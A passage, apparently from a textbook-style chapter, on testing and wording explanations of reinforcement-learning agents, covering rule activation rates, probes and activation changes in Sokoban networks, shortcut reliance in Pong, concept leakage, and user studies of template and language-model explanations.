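If the policy moves down in 80 frames and the rules produce "down" in 72 of them, the activation rate for "down" is 90%. The formula doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that produced "down" in every frame would score 100%. The activation rate should therefore appear next to the share of predicted "down" moves that the policy made.

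Veronese and colleagues tested the measure on two robots that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. The warehouse is an 11 × 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are wanted at any time, and each robot sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it. During training, the overall activation rate of the rules rose from about 8% to almost 30%. The paper describes this total as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, which could exceed 100%, so the figures are best compared with each other. The rate for loading a shelf rose considerably, while the rates for movements hardly changed. The researchers suggest that movements are harder to capture in rules because a robot can often replace one with others, such as a right turn with three left turns.

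They also applied the rules from this warehouse to logs from harder ones, including a 20 × 10 grid with 80 shelves. Activation rates generally fell, most on the larger grids, but the rate for loading stayed high. This is a stricter test than new games in the same warehouse, and the results suggest that the loading rules are more trustworthy than the others.

Another of their measures, feature coverage, is the share of rule conditions that mention a given predicate. The rules they print for one robot have 24 conditions, not counting numerical limits. Ten concern what the robot is carrying (42%), eight concern a wanted shelf (33%), and the delivery point and the other robot account for three each (12.5%). But coverage only counts mentions, so a condition has the same weight whether its rule applies once or a thousand times.

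To see which predicates mattered for the predictions, Veronese and colleagues randomly swapped values inside them and recalculated the activation rate. For example, they turned "carrying a wanted shelf" into "carrying an unwanted shelf". The rate dropped most when they scrambled what the robot was carrying or where the wanted shelves were, and least when they scrambled the other robot's position.

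Swapping values in the description shows what the rules depend on, which may not be what the policy depends on, because the policy's observation stays the same. Suppose the vocabulary for Pong includes the ball but not the opponent, and the policy follows the opponent. Rules learned from that policy would mention the ball, and scrambling the ball's position in the description would ruin their predictions, even though the policy never used the ball.

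### Reading the predicate from the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the value of a predicate from a network's internal activity. If g is the list of activity values at one step, a linear probe uses learned weights wₖ to calculate a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k, then picks the answer with the highest score. The probe has to be simple because a large classifier might compute the predicate itself from other information in that activity.

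In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find out whether an agent that plays Sokoban plans ahead. In their version of the game, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has no built-in model of the game, so the agent would have to have learned any planning it does.

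Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square, so a probe that reads one square has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, using F1 averaged over the five answers because "never" is correct for so many squares that plain accuracy would be misleading.

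The baseline was the same kind of probe applied to the raw observation. If a simple classifier could predict the agent's route from the board alone, success with the network's activity would prove little. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the board. Probes of the network's activity barely improved when they could read a 3 × 3 patch of squares, which suggests that the network stores each fact at the square it concerns.

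Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions improved over these rounds, as they should if the network was improving a plan.

But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. In Pong, the ball's pixels enter the network, so a probe on an early layer may well find the ball even if the policy follows the opponent. The probe might also be relying on the opponent's position. Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's, so a probe trained on ordinary play could predict "the ball is above the paddle" from the opponent's height and lose almost no accuracy. Its predictions need to be checked on frames where the two heights differ.

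A probe that fails is also inconclusive, because the network may store the predicate in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

### Changing the network's activity

Bush and colleagues went on to change the activity that their probes had read. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, in which the agent normally takes the short one. To square after square of the short route they added the probe's weights for "never", and to the first square of the long route they added the weights for the right direction. For each square the change is

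g′ = g + wₖ.

An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels for redirecting the agent and 200 for redirecting a box, made from 25 designs of each type in eight orientations. As a control, they added weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

| Redirected | Layer | Success with trained probes (%) | Success with random probes (%) |
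|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| Agent | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| Agent | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Box | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Box | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Box | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent's route clearly depends on this information. The controls' success rates varied between random probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of these probes must have diverted the agent quite often. A single successful change would therefore have been weak evidence that the agent uses the information.

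In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar Sokoban network and found that they often didn't need probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. Many channels already stand for a movement in one direction, such as "a box on this square will go right". Using 10,000 steps of play, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often a change to the network made the agent switch to an action they had chosen.

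| What they changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Box movement, with probes | 82.5 |
| Box movement, in the channels | 86.3 |
| Agent movement, with probes | 20.7 |
| Agent movement, in the channels | 53.2 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Next action, pooled over all squares | 99.7 |

The scores for agent movement are low partly because these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included steps in which it was pushing one. So a network can represent a fact throughout a game but use it only some of the time. The higher rates Bush and colleagues found for the agent's route don't contradict this, because they changed several squares over a whole episode, in levels designed for the purpose.

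The highest scores in the table are the least useful for an explanation because they belong to channels that hold the next action, and changing such a channel changes the action. The explanation "The paddle moved up because the network had selected up" would pass this test without explaining why the network selected up.

Taufeeque and colleagues also removed information by repeatedly clearing the memory of chosen channels, while still letting the network recompute their values from the current observation. Clearing the 59 channels that hold planned paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels.

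Changing a network's internal activity can push it into a state that never occurs in play, where its response may be weak evidence of how it normally makes decisions. The change can also affect more than the researcher intended. For example, if the training frames for a Pong probe always show the ball and the opponent at nearly the same height, adding the probe's weights for "the ball is above" to the network's activity may also alter how the network represents the opponent.

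### Changing the picture

Researchers can test whether an agent uses an object by changing it on the screen, without interpreting the network. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent in Pong invisible, the agents' scores collapsed.

Hiding the opponent changes how the game looks, so researchers have also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops being informative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes this version. A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent freezes until the agent has played the ball.

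They tested six image-based agents, each named after its training method. A Pong game ends when one player reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Freezing the opponent makes the game easier, if anything. Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people each practise one of 15 Atari games and then play an altered version of it. On average, people improved in 13 of the games, including Pong.

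The agents could have lost for a reason other than relying on the opponent. A network can fail because the picture is unlike its training data. In the same study, five agents that scored above 90 in the game Boxing fell to between −3 and −1 when the player's figure changed colour. In the altered Pong, every object looks normal, but the agents had rarely seen the ball and the opponent at very different heights. So the losses are strong evidence that the opponent's position affects five of these agents, but they don't show that the agents compare the heights of the two paddles. The decision tree of the agent that Delfosse and colleagues inspected does contain that comparison.

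IMPALA lost only three points, and the 95% confidence intervals for its two scores overlap. So an agent that learns from images doesn't necessarily rely on the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may be the reason, but IMPALA also has a different network, and they didn't test the two separately.

Such shortcuts seem to depend on how reliable the misleading cue is. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to choose a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needed that tool. The agents relied on the cue more as its correlation with the task rose, and the effect largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80%. That figure comes from a very different task, so it isn't a threshold for Pong. Still, the opponent's paddle is an extremely reliable cue, at 99.6%. An obvious remedy is to have the opponent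 stand still in some training games.

Changing the reward can also help. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the shortcuts disappeared when the researchers rewarded agents according to whether a tool was necessary, and performance did not drop. Delfosse and colleagues gave their Pong agents an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and found that these agents did not rely on the opponent.

### Policies that receive only predicates

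It is easier to tell whether the policy uses the description if the description is its only input. A predicate that appears in the policy's rules then affects its actions, at least in the states where those rules apply.

In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) trained policies to stack blocks and to walk along a cliff. Each policy is a set of weighted logic rules, and training adjusts the weights based on reward. In the block tasks, a handwritten program gives the policy facts such as on(a, b), meaning block a is on block b, and top(a), meaning nothing is on block a. Jiang and Luo report near-optimal play, and good results when they changed the starting positions or the problem size.

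Later systems apply the idea to video games. Blüml and colleagues mention NUDGE (2023), whose policies are logic rules about objects, and INSIGHT (2024), which restricts the policy to polynomials of object properties. They also describe a 2025 successor in which a language model helps generate the predicates, and both the rules and a neural network contribute to decisions. The rules in such a hybrid can be accurate and still omit the network's part in a decision.

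A policy can also take sentences as input. Rahman and Xue (2024), in *Natural Language-based State Representation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, converted images into plain-language descriptions and trained policies on the text. They report that these policies generalised better than policies trained directly on the images, and they attribute the difference to irrelevant detail in the images. Although the text is the policy's actual input, someone still has to check which parts of it affect the action.

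The loss in reward can be small. Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents, called SCoBots, for 20 million frames, the same number as the image-based agents in the comparison. "Selected concepts" means that the researchers removed the inputs they considered unnecessary. In Kangaroo and Skiing, they also added rewards for behaviour they wanted.

| Game | Image-based agent | SCoBot, all concepts | SCoBot, selected concepts |
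|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

In Pong, the selection left out the opponent, and the score didn't drop. The agent learned to return the ball at steep angles that make it hard for the opponent to reach. In Boxing, selecting the concepts lowered the score by 28 points.

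The comparison favors SCoBots in two ways. They received object positions from the console's memory, so they never had to find the objects on the screen. The image-based agents also had little training. Blüml and colleagues trained an image-based agent for 200 million frames, and it scored about 8,600 in Asterix and 13,500 in Kangaroo. SCoBots might also improve with ten times the training, but the table doesn't show whether they would improve as much as the image-based agents.

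A policy with readable inputs can still make decisions that are hard to read. To build a SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues train a small neural network on the relations between objects and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree. When they removed the relations and left only the properties of single objects, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the networks did noticeably worse in only one. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a network can compute the relations itself. It can also compute relations that the vocabulary doesn't include, so a neural policy that receives the heights of both paddles could compare them without a predicate for that comparison.

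### How extra information leaks through

Concept leakage occurs when an input carries more information than its name suggests. Suppose the paddle policy receives a classifier's estimated probability that the ball is above the paddle, and the classifier and the policy learn together from the same reward. When the ball is above the paddle, the classifier might learn to output 0.95 if the opponent is also above the paddle and 0.75 if the opponent is below it. A reader would take both numbers to mean "the ball is probably above", but the policy could use the difference to follow the opponent.

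Numbers can leak much more information than true-or-false predicates. A predicate carries at most one bit, but a number from 0 to 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. Four predicates can distinguish only 16 situations, while four such numbers can distinguish 101⁴, or about 104 million.

In their experiments, Jiang and Luo avoid this with a handwritten program that passes on only which facts are true. Their method also allows replacing that program with a neural network trained together with the rules, and that would make leakage possible.

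They did have to deal with a related problem at the other end of the policy, where the rules give each action a value between 0 and 1. The obvious way to turn these values into probabilities is to divide each by their sum. If the rules give "up" 0.3, "down" 0.1 and "stay" 0, the paddle moves up with probability 0.75. But it would do exactly the same with values of 0.003 and 0.001, so a rule with almost no weight could control the paddle. When the values add up to less than 1, Jiang and Luo instead divide the missing amount equally among the actions:

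| Action | Value from the rules | Equal share of the missing 0.6 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| down | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| stay | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With values of 0.003 and 0.001, all three probabilities would be close to a third. The policy can strongly favor an action only by giving it a value near 1, so the weights in its rules mean roughly what they appear to mean. Jiang and Luo say that simple division led to "tricky policies" in practice.

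Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier multi-agent system that, by design, has an optional connection carrying unnamed information around the concepts to the part that selects the action. They left such a connection out of SCoBots to keep the decisions understandable. Text can also carry information that it doesn't state. If a captioning program mentions the opponent first whenever the opponent is high on the screen, a policy could respond to the order of the sentences rather than their content. And when reward shapes a predicate, as in GRAIL, the predicate's meaning can change while its name stays the same.

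A quick check is to round every input to 0 or 1 before it reaches the policy. If the actions stay the same, the policy wasn't using the decimals. If they change, the cause may be leakage or legitimate use of the classifier's uncertainty. A more specific check is to move only the opponent in the picture and see whether the value for above(ball, paddle) changes. The ball and the agent's paddle haven't moved, so any change in that value comes from something the predicate isn't supposed to describe.

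### A test plan for the paddle game

Suppose we want to test the explanation "the paddle moved because of where the ball's path ends". The two rival explanations are that the policy uses only the ball's current height and that it follows the opponent. The policy receives two frames, as before.

The tester first scores all three rules on ordinary games not used to build the explanation. Any rule that scores badly can be dropped. The remaining rules will probably have similar scores, because ordinary play contains few frames on which they differ.

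The tester next creates such frames by combining four ball movements with two opponent positions, y = 60 and y = 100, while keeping the agent's paddle at y = 80 and the ball nine frames away. The opponent's paddle is equally tall in both positions. Each of the eight combinations has 100 versions that differ only in the displayed score and in small vertical shifts of the whole scene. The last two columns show how often an imaginary policy moves up.

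| Ball's height in the two frames | Path ends at | Move if only the ball's height matters | Move if the path matters | Up moves, opponent at 60 | Up moves, opponent at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, then 63 | 90 | up | down | 96 | 8 |
| 62, then 63 | 72 | up | up | 98 | 12 |
| 100, then 97 | 70 | down | up | 90 | 4 |
| 98, then 97 | 88 | down | down | 88 | 2 |

Each factor's effect is the difference between two averages. The policy moves up in 93% of cases when the opponent is at 60 and in 6.5% when the opponent is at 100, a difference of 86.5 percentage points. The difference is 7.5 points for the ball's height (53.5% when it is above the paddle, 46% when it is below) and 2.5 points for the end of its path (51% and 48.5%). This policy follows the opponent, so "because of where the ball's path ends" is the wrong explanation, however well it predicted the policy's moves in ordinary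 games.

The pattern is also evidence against the objection that the unfamiliar pictures merely confused the policy. A ball at 63 with an opponent at 100 hardly ever occurs in play, but a confused policy would probably have moved erratically or stuck to one action in all the unusual cases. Instead, its moves reversed along with the opponent. As a control, the tester can also move something irrelevant, such as the displayed score, by the same 40 pixels. If that changes the moves almost as much, the original result is only weak evidence that the policy uses the opponent's position.

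The tester then runs whole games to see whether the effect matters for play, one set with the opponent hidden or frozen and another with the ball hidden and the opponent moving normally. A policy that follows the opponent should fail in the first set and still return many balls in the second. A policy that uses the ball should show the opposite pattern. A policy that fails in both sets may need both objects, or may break down whenever the picture changes.

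If the network's internal activity is available, the edited frames are also good training data for probes, because the heights of the ball and the opponent are no longer correlated in them. The tester can train a probe for each height, change the activity along each probe's direction in turn, and compare the effects on the action with those of random changes of the same size.

These tests should be repeated with the ball missing from the latest frame. Because Pong's ball flickers, a policy might use the ball when it is visible and the opponent when it is not. Averaging over both kinds of frame would then show a moderate effect for each object, and an explanation that named only one of them would be wrong for part of every game. If the two sets of results differ, the program needs a predicate for whether the ball is visible, and it should give the ball as the reason only in frames where the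 test found that the ball decided the move.

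## Wording the explanation and testing it on people

Once the program has a set of predicates, an action, and perhaps some evidence about which predicates affected the action, it has to turn them into a sentence for a person. It can fill in a fixed template, use a model trained on human commentary, or prompt a large language model to write the text.

### One frame, four wordings

The table shows invented sentences about the steep ball. The ball is above the paddle but not near it. It is approaching and descending, and its path ends below the paddle. The paddle has just moved down. Italics mark words that these predicates and the logged action don't support.

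| Method | Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "The paddle moved down *because* the ball's path ended below it." | Only tests on the policy can support "because". |
| Model trained on human commentary | "I *saw* the ball coming down *fast*, so I *hurried* to get under it." | No predicate covers speed, and the policy may not use the ball. |
| Language model given predicates | "The ball is above the paddle but falling *quickly*, so the paddle moves down *to meet it near the bottom of the screen*." | The ball will arrive at y = 90 on a screen 210 pixels high, so "near the bottom" is false. |
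| Language model given whole games | "The agent *anticipates* where the ball will land and *always* gets there *early*." | One frame can't show what the agent always does, and even a full log can't show that it anticipates anything. |

The third sentence also leaves out where the ball's path ends, which is the fact that makes the move sensible. A check therefore has to count missing facts as well as invented ones. Three of the sentence's six claims have support (the ball is above the paddle, it is falling, the paddle moves down), and it mentions only two of the five predicates.

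A program can automate this check by asking a second language model to list the predicates a sentence asserts, then comparing that list with the original. The second model can also make mistakes. A template doesn't need the check, because the predicate that filled each slot is already known.

### Why Terra and colleagues kept templates

Terra and colleagues use a language model only to interpret questions. They write the answers with a template, which merges neighbouring levels of a feature so that a condition can read "below medium".

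The result is accurate but tiring to read. The sample answer to "When will you uptilt?" begins with five conditions, on interference, signal quality, signal strength, throughput and the antenna's current tilt. These are followed by "or", five more conditions, and another "or". The first group ends with "(19.31%)", but it is unclear whether this is a share of all the uptilts or of the times the conditions held. An engineer could check every claim, but few people would remember the answer.

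Terra and colleagues kept the template because it saves computation and because language models are not designed to process numerical information. They also tried three language models, DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the observations.

The paper gives no error rates for this trial, so it is unclear how bad the results were. The models also had to summarise the data retrieved for a question, which is harder than rewording a finished list of predicates. The trial is a good reason not to give a small model a table of measurements, but it is weaker evidence against using a current model just to put five predicates into a sentence.

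People usually criticise templates as rigid. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, call them brittle and unable to express unexpected behaviour. The problem lies partly in the limited vocabulary of predicates, and a language model that receives only those predicates can only guess at what they leave out.

### Commentary learned from people

In 2018, Upol Ehsan and colleagues proposed a method called rationalization. People think aloud while they play a game such as Frogger, and a neural network learns to translate game states and actions into similar comments. The network then comments on an agent's moves as if a person had made them.

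The comments can be plausible without being grounded in the agent's state, because training rewards the network for producing the words a person would probably use. Suppose one Pong policy uses the ball's path and another follows the opponent, and both move down in the same frame. The network receives the same frame and action for both, so it has no basis for giving different reasons. Since human players go for the ball, it will probably produce "I moved down to reach the ball" for both, which is false for the second policy.

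The people who supplied the comments may have described their own reasons correctly. The error is in attributing those reasons to an agent that may have different ones. People also know things that may not be available to the policy, such as where the ball was ten frames ago or what the game is about.

A template that works from a log can't distinguish the two policies either, but its designer can remove the claim about reasons and leave "The paddle moved down. The ball's path ended below it." Removing the reasons from a commentary model's output is harder, because they are much of what it learned to produce.

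### Summaries written by a language model

The most detailed case for language models comes from SySLLM, a system that describes an agent's general behaviour instead of single decisions. In *From Actions to Words*, the later version of the paper, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine agents. Seven were in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and two were in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft.

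SySLLM first turns each observation and action into text. In these experiments, it used handwritten rules to produce captions listing the visible objects and their positions, so the language model started from something close to a predicate description. It received 50 captioned episodes per agent in MiniGrid and five in Crafter, with the rewards and a description of the task. When a log was too long for the model, SySLLM summarised parts of it and then summarised the summaries.

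The model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a different summary each time, so SySLLM asks for several and picks one. It converts each summary Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ) that represents its meaning, and averages the K lists:

c = (1/K) Σ φ(Tᵢ).

It then ranks the summaries by their distance from the average, c, and takes the one in the middle of the ranking. It assumes that summaries close to c are general and those further away are more specific. But this step compares the summaries only with each other, not with the log, so it won't remove a mistake that most of them share.

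### How many of the claims had support

To look for unsupported claims, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning. Each student watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote a summary. The researchers split all the summaries into individual claims and matched them, counting a partial match as half a match. The students also judged claims from SySLLM that were missing from their own summaries.

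On average, SySLLM covered 84% of the students' claims, and 84% of its own claims had support. Support ranged from 77% for an agent that avoids moving obstacles to 93% for a Crafter agent. The paper describes this as minimal hallucination, which seems generous. In a summary with ten claims, 84% could mean that one claim has no support and another has only partial support, and the reader can't tell which ones.

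All the students who judged one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls". The agent can turn or move forward, but a log contains no action called checking. In another summary, an agent "jumps" a gap in a lava field. The paper cites the agent's 100% success rate as support, but MiniGrid has no jump action, so the agent walks through the gap.

The highest support score, 93%, went to the summary of an agent that picked its actions at random. Criticisms in this summary include that the agent tries to craft things without understanding what they require and doesn't learn from past failures. This is a fair description of what happens on the screen, but it is misleading as an explanation because the agent had no ability to understand or learn. The students' judgements therefore show that the summaries describe behaviour fairly well, but not whether they give the right reasons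 for it.

### Which explanations people like

Admoni and colleagues then tested the summaries on 192 people recruited online. The study used three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One was competent, one could see only the nearest cells, and one acted at random. Participants watched a video of one of the first two, then rated SySLLM's summary and a highlights video, which showed important and varied moments of the agent's behaviour. The summary got higher ratings on all eight questions, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. This is good evidence that people prefer a written summary to a collection of clips, but it doesn't show that they would prefer a language model's text to a template, because the study didn't test a template.

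Templates did well in a different comparison. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, by Peng, Xing and colleagues, describes HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventures such as *Zork* and stores what it learns as a network of facts. To explain an action, HEX-RL puts the facts it weighted most heavily in its calculations into templates such as "I have [object]". These facts are more closely connected to the policy than a commentary model's reasons are, although a high weight doesn't prove that a fact changed the decision.

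Forty participants each compared ten pairs of explanations, one from HEX-RL's templates and the other made up of words extracted from the game's text. They judged which explanation gave them more confidence that the agent had made the right choice, which sounded more like human thinking, and which helped them understand the choice. The majority preferred the templates on all three questions. Those who preferred the extracts called them intuitive but often incoherent, and found the templates more robotic.

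The answers to the three questions were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.67 to 0.89. Participants may have been reporting one overall impression three times. If so, when participants in such a study say an explanation helps them understand, they mean little more than that they like it.

Peng and colleagues also tested explanations that link an action to a later one, such as going up a tree to take an egg. Participants rated these about the same as the step-by-step facts on most questions, but significantly higher for understanding the agent's actions in light of its goal. This suggests that explanations for the paddle game should also say what a move leads to, for example, "Moving down brings the paddle level with the ball's path."

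### Learning the game from an explanation

A more demanding test is whether people can use the explanation. Das, Chernova and Kim tested this in *State2Explanation* by measuring whether explanations improved people's own play. Their system learns to match game situations with sentences from fixed templates. Each sentence must relate the action to the goal, so in chess "king safety" would qualify but "knight in A4" would not.

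Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent play with one type of explanation or none, and then played three more. The Connect 4 study had 75 participants in five groups. Those who read the system's explanations improved more than those who received no information, only the agent's next move, or that move plus numerical values for all the options.

The same kind of explanation didn't help in a Lunar Lander study with 105 participants in seven groups. The game requires many actions in quick succession, and a phrase such as "decreases velocity" applies to almost all of them. Participants improved significantly more than those without explanations only when Das and colleagues both removed reasons that weren't urgent and combined repeated steps into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. A paddle explanation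 that changes at every frame would probably need both revisions too.

Better play doesn't show that people understood the agent. "Move down when the ball's path ends below the paddle" is good advice for a beginner, even if the agent is really following the opponent. The Connect 4 results also suggest this. The system chose the wrong explanation about 14% of the time, yet participants improved about as much as a group that always received the correct one. With around 15 people per group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

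### Predicting the next action

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, tested *CAPS* graphs, which group similar states and label each group with predicates, on 163 online workers. Each worker saw one still picture from MountainCar and at most one type of graph, and had to predict the car's next action. Those with a graph also had to find the group that matched the picture.

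| What people received | People | Correct group (%) | Correct action (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3 | – |
| Graph without words or pictures | 39 | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42 | 47 | 16 |
| *CAPS* graph with sentences | 46 | 78 | 87 | 70 |

(The paper's abstract gives 80% for *CAPS* and 10% for the next best graph, which doesn't match these results.)

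Without a graph, only one person in 33 chose the right action, whereas random guessing among the three actions would have produced about 11 correct answers. This is probably because people expect the car to drive towards the goal, although it often has to back away first. Human commentary can also be unreliable for this reason, since the first explanation that comes to mind would usually have been wrong here.

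*CAPS* clearly helped, but the wording may not be the only reason. The three graphs also grouped the states differently, so the study can't separate the effect of the sentences from the effect of better groups. The researchers also told participants the correct group before asking about the action, so the second question mostly tested whether participants could read the right arrow.

SySLLM's study also tested whether people could recognise an agent. Participants read a summary or watched a highlights video, then had to pick out the same agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance. There was no significant difference between them, so the format that three quarters of people preferred didn't measurably improve recognition.

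### Confidence and over-reliance

Terra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred text to graphics regardless of their expertise. The research also found that text could lead people to over-rely on AI, which means accepting its decisions or explanations even when they are wrong.

Part of the SySLLM result fits this concern. When participants had to recognise the short-sighted agent, those who had read the text were more confident than those who had watched the highlights, but not significantly more accurate. One participant remarked that the agent in the video seemed to turn random corners and that "the summary explains why". The language model that wrote the summary had received only a log of observations, actions and rewards, which isn't enough to establish why the agent turned.

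Liu and colleagues measured confidence in a second study, in which students explored *CAPS* graphs and asked "what if" questions. In MountainCar, 48% of the 44 participants became more confident, 18% became less confident, and the rest didn't change. (The abstract gives 68.2% for the first figure.) Those who became more confident also did best when asked how many steps the agent would need, with 95% correct. These results are encouraging, but the study had no group without explanations, so some of the gain in confidence may have come from spending time with the task.

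In a simpler grid world, 31 of 51 participants started at the highest confidence level, and only 55% of them answered the question about steps correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident people didn't consult the graph. But some less confident groups did equally badly, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

HEX-RL's first question can accidentally reward over-reliance because it favours explanations that make people more confident in the agent's choice. A good explanation should make people less confident when that choice is a mistake.

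None of these studies gave people a deliberately wrong explanation to see whether they would notice. The paddle game can be used for such a test. Suppose the policy follows the opponent, but one group of people reads that the paddle moves towards the ball's height. In ordinary play, this wrong explanation would predict about 98% of the moves, so the people who read it would seem to understand the agent.

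The results would differ on the edited frames from the earlier test plan. People who trust the explanation about the ball would predict 54% of the moves correctly, little better than tossing a coin, while people who had read that the paddle follows the opponent would predict 93%. A third group gets no explanation, to show how well people predict without one. If the first group does worse than the third, the explanation about the ball has misled them.

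Testing whether people can find an agent's faults requires a separate question, such as "What would happen if the opponent became invisible?" Someone who has understood this policy would expect it to miss the ball. Liu and colleagues came closest to this when they asked participants whether the agent's behaviour was optimal in scenarios the participants had made up. But their agents performed the tasks well, so there were few faults to find.

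### Putting uncertainty into words

A robot that travels with a person may have to answer "How sure are you?" *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that answers this question for a robot navigating an office building. The robot has programs called Advisors, each with one aim, such as getting close to the target or staying away from obstacles. Each Advisor scores every possible action from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the action with the highest total.

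To calculate how sure it is, the system first measures agreement. If n Advisors give an action a total of C points, p = C/10n is the share of the maximum score, and

G = 2p(1 − p).

A value near 0 means agreement, and a value near 0.5 means conflict. The system also calculates T, the number of standard deviations by which the action's total exceeds the average total of all the actions. The confidence level is L = (0.5 − G) × T.

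| Confidence level L | Wording |
|---|---|
| up to 0.0375 | "I'm not sure" |
| above 0.0375, up to 0.375 | "I'm only somewhat sure" |
| above 0.375 | "I'm really sure" |

In the paper's example, four Advisors give the winning action 10, 10, 2 and 0 points, so p = 22/40 = 0.55 and G = 0.495. The four actions total 5, 19, 21 and 22 points, so T is about 0.66 and L is about 0.003. The robot answers that it isn't sure because its reasons conflict.

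This is a sensible answer, but the formula doesn't really measure agreement. If all four Advisors gave the action 5 points, they would agree exactly, yet G would be 0.5 and the robot would report that its reasons conflict. If all four gave it 1 point, G would be 0.18, which the system words as "I've got many reasons".

In simulated trips to 230 destinations, the robot made about 85,000 decisions by adding up scores. It would have said it was "not sure" about 55% of them, "only somewhat sure" about 43% and "really sure" about 2%. Korpan and colleagues call the match between numbers and phrases ad hoc. They chose the ranges by looking through thousands of decisions and had not yet tested the phrases on people. They also don't report whether the "really sure" decisions turned out better than the others, as a listener would probably assume.

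"Probably" has the same weakness. One reader may take it to mean 55% and another 90%. A designer can ask a sample of readers what percentage they take it to mean and, if the answers vary widely, print the number next to the word. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, and readers should be able to tell what it is a percentage of, which they can't with the 19.31% in the antenna example.

An explanation also needs to make clear which claim is uncertain. "The paddle probably moved down because the ball's path ended below it" could express doubt about the path or about the reason. Putting the path and the reason in separate sentences avoids the ambiguity.

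| What is uncertain | Wording |
|---|---|
| Where the ball's path ends | "The paddle moved down. The ball's path probably ended below it (64%)." |
| What the policy usually does | "When the ball's path ended below the paddle, the paddle moved down in 58 of 60 logged frames." |
| Why the paddle moved | "The paddle moved down. I cannot tell whether it was following the ball or the opponent." |

"I cannot tell" should also come with a reason. A program may be unable to tell where the ball's path ends because the ball isn't visible, or because the path ends almost level with the paddle's centre. Both could give a probability of 50%, but if the ball isn't visible, the detector or the picture may need attention, whereas if the path ends near the paddle's centre, the measurements may be fine and the paddle may hardly have to move.
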